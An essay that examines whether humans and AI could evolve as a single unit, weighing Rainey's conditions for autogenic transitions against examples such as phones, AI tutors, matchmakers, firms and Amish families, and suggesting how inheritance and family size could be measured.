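In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, published in PNAS in 2025, Rainey and Hochberg imagine an AI spread through the world's institutions. It advises people, learns from them and probably changes its own code, but doesn't reproduce (quoted in Bownds, 2025). In the most extreme outcome, this AI would coordinate people's memories and decisions, while people would reproduce and supply the energy.

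People and AI could become a single evolving unit through a feedback loop in which people train AI, AI changes what people do, and managing without it gets harder. *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025), from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, lists early signs of this, such as AI's influence on people's careers and choice of partner. Selection could then favour the people or groups that worked best with AI. Bownds takes the paper to mean that rival cultures would increasingly compete as mixtures of people and AI.

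Depending on something doesn't make you a single evolving unit with it. People depend on wheat, but a farmer and a field don't reproduce as one organism. A single worldwide AI also has no rivals, which was the problem with Kelly's technium. Rainey himself now seems to accept much of this. In his 2026 paper, he says that an AI that persists without reproducing could change how selection acts on people, but that it stays largely outside full Darwinian individuality unless the combination of people and AI reproduces.

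### Parts that a lineage makes for itself

The comparison with mitochondria has another weakness, which is that the bacterium was already a separate organism before it entered its host cell, whereas people make AI. Rainey (2026) starts from this difference in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*. He uses "autogenic transition" for a case in which a lineage produces a new part and its offspring inherit that part as a component of a new kind of individual.

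Lineages often produce new things without any such transition. A cell sometimes copies a gene twice, and the spare copy may take on a new function, but it remains part of the same organism. At the other extreme, a few cancers in dogs, Tasmanian devils and shellfish spread from animal to animal and evolve as separate lineages long after the animal they came from has died. An autogenic transition would fall between these extremes, because the new part would neither remain an ordinary organ nor escape.

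AI could take part in a transition by reproducing independently, like the evolvable AI that Müller and colleagues warn about, and then forming a partnership with people. But Rainey considers AI that parents pass to their children the clearest candidate for the autogenic kind. The combination of person and AI would have to meet four conditions:

1. Parents reliably pass the AI to their offspring.
2. Combinations differ from one another.
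3. The offspring's combination resembles the parents' combination.
4. The combination reproduces as a unit, and the differences affect how many descendant combinations it leaves.

Rainey wants biologists to be able to recognise this if it happens, but he isn't forecasting that it will, according to Max Planck Society's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026).

Beaver dams and cities both change the lives of those who live with them, but they fail the test because those who leave don't usually take a copy with them. Young beavers usually leave home and build dams of their own, and an unusually long dam at home doesn't by itself make theirs long. Similarly, a family that moves from London to Leeds doesn't found a small London there. Ancient Greek colonies came closer, because settlers brought their gods and calendar from the mother city, but few modern cities begin that way.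 The lack of copying explains the failure better than the reason Rainey gave in an October 2025 draft of the paper, which was that each dam or city must be rebuilt. A dam can outlast the beavers that built it, as he acknowledges in the published version.

### Phones, tutors and matchmakers

The phone in this table is real, while the tutor and the matchmaker are thought experiments.

| Condition | Phone | AI tutor used from infancy (thought experiment) | AI that influences choice of partner (thought experiment) |
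|---|---|---|---|
| Parents pass it on | Sometimes, as an old handset or a shared subscription | Only if someone copies the parent's tutor for the child | No |
| Combinations differ | Yes | Yes, if each tutor learns from its user | Only slightly, if one company serves everybody |
| Offspring's combination resembles the parents' | A little | Depends on how much survives updates and the child's own use | No |
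| Combination reproduces as a unit | No | Possibly, if tutors affect family size | No, it affects births but not the copying of matchmakers |

Rainey points out that parents already hand down phones with the apps and information still on them. But most children soon change the apps, open their own accounts and replace the phone.

The tutor is a better candidate for forming such a unit with its user. Suppose a girl uses one from infancy, and it builds up a detailed record of how she learns. When she has a son, he gets a copy of the tutor. If it teaches him much as the original taught her, the pairing of person and tutor has a line of descent. Selection would then favour the tutors whose users raised the most children, even if other tutors taught better. A tutor that encouraged its users to study until they were 35 might die out because they had fewer children, even if it made them happy.

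An AI that influences people's choice of partner could change human genes over many generations, as farming did. But it would be part of people's environment, as a dam is part of a beaver's, because the couple's children wouldn't inherit it. For humans and the AI to evolve as a single unit, families would have to pass down their own matchmaking AIs, and the AIs that led to more children would have to be copied more.

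### Why no version belongs to a family

Current AI models are replaced too quickly to become heirlooms. OpenAI added GPT-4o to ChatGPT and removed it within 21 months, while a human generation lasts 25 years or more. A family could keep its personal records and move them to each new model, but something might be lost each time. Suppose there are two updates a year, and each preserves 95% of what makes a family's AI distinctive. After 30 years, less than 5% is left. If each update preserves 99%, more than half is left, so inheritance could still work, but only if each update preserved nearly everything distinctive.

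Millions of people also share the same model. If they all get the same answers, human-AI combinations differ little in their AI part, however much people rely on it. And if people can copy a friend's settings, an AI can spread without its user having children, which weakens the link that kept the bacterium and its host together.

Finally, companies own the models and can change every copy at once. A company might sell inheritance as a service, but it would stop once the service no longer made money, even if it still helped families to have children. In 2023, Rainey worried that governments or religious groups could tamper with what parents pass on, and a company would have similar power.

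He has since suggested that businesses, not families, might be the evolving units. Firms vary and compete, but they rarely produce offspring that resemble them, because training staff and transferring know-how are expensive. If AI agents held a firm's routines and knowledge, its owners could copy the agents, hire new people and open a second firm much like the first. Schönfeldt argues in a short conference abstract, *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, that such firms could bring about a transition without anyone intending it.

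This fits the speed of AI far better than family lines do, since a firm could reproduce several times within a decade. But the employees wouldn't reproduce with it. Their children might work for anyone, whereas a mitochondrion has no descendants outside the cell's lineage. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* describes the parts' loss of independent reproduction as a mark of these transitions. A firm that copies itself and recruits strangers looks more like a franchise than an organism, though it might still favour employees who do as the AI tells them, as Rainey expects.

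People and AI could also become closely linked without evolving together. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, distinguishes five levels of integration, from a tool someone can put down to an AI that helps maintain and revise a person's memories. Shi considers the last level unproven, and it wouldn't require inheritance even if it happened.

### Would it be good for people?

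If AI passed only from parents to children, selection would tend to work against AI that reduced the number of children its users had, as it does with parasites that pass only from parent to offspring. But selection could still favour an AI that gave its users larger families and worse health, as farming seems to have done.

Becoming part of a single organism with AI wouldn't rule out servitude either. Rainey warns that people could end up like mitochondria, essential but subordinate, and that having created AI would not protect them. Hochberg is calmer, saying in the Max Planck release that such a change would be "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening", because the parts also lost their autonomy in earlier transitions, which produced more complex and stable forms of life. That is a fair description of the cell, but it doesn't answer the worry about people, who, presumably unlike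 bacteria, can suffer from losing their freedom.

### Measuring inheritance and family size

Nobody seems to have collected the relevant data, and anyone who has used a chatbot since infancy is still a small child. To measure inheritance, researchers could compare children who received a copy of a parent's AI with siblings who started with a fresh one. Comparing siblings matters because children resemble their parents in language, income and interests, which would make their AIs similar without any copying. If the copied AIs still gave advice recognisably similar to that of the parent's AI 20 years later, and the fresh ones didn't, the AI would be heritable.

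Researchers would also have to count how many children the users of each variant raised, adjusting for income, education and religion. If the users of one variant raised more, that would support the proposal only if the children who inherited the variant also raised more. If they didn't, or if inherited AIs soon resembled the parents' AIs no more than they resembled other people's, family lines would not be evolving units. A fall in births among all AI users wouldn't support the proposal, because it would favour no variant over another.

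Some traditions already show the pattern that AI would have to match. Amish families in North America are large, most of their children stay in the church, and the population has doubled about every 20 years. The example also raises a difficulty for Rainey's conditions, because a family and its religion seem to meet them about as well as a family and its AI would. His draft excludes language, which every child acquires, partly because language has no evolutionary interests apart from those of its speakers. But an AI that reproduced only when parents copied it wouldn't have separate interests either.

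A smaller difference would take a long time to matter. Suppose the users of one variant raise 2.2 children each and everyone else raises 2, with perfect inheritance from one parent. The variant would need 48 generations, or more than 1,400 years, to go from 1% of families to half. In 2023 Rainey called such transitions "imminently realizable". A government could pass the law next year, but selection among families would be far slower than almost any change in AI.

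### Five questions for a human–AI unit

1. What do people copy? At present they copy models and sometimes hand down accounts or devices. A combined unit would require parents to pass on a particular AI along with their genes.
2. Do variants differ in spread, and do copies inherit the difference? AI products certainly differ in spread, but through sales and downloads. There is no evidence that they spread through their users' children.
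3. Who selects, and for what? Companies and customers do now. Under Rainey's law, the government would require the copying, but differences in family size would decide which variants became common, so the selection among them would be blind.
4. Do people change in ways that aid the copying? They increasingly rely on AI. For a combined unit, they would have to rely on it to raise children, and on their own family's version in particular.
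5. Could people stop it? At the start they could repeal the law or give a child a fresh AI. If Rainey is right that dependence would eventually make the law unnecessary, repealing it after that point would no longer be enough.
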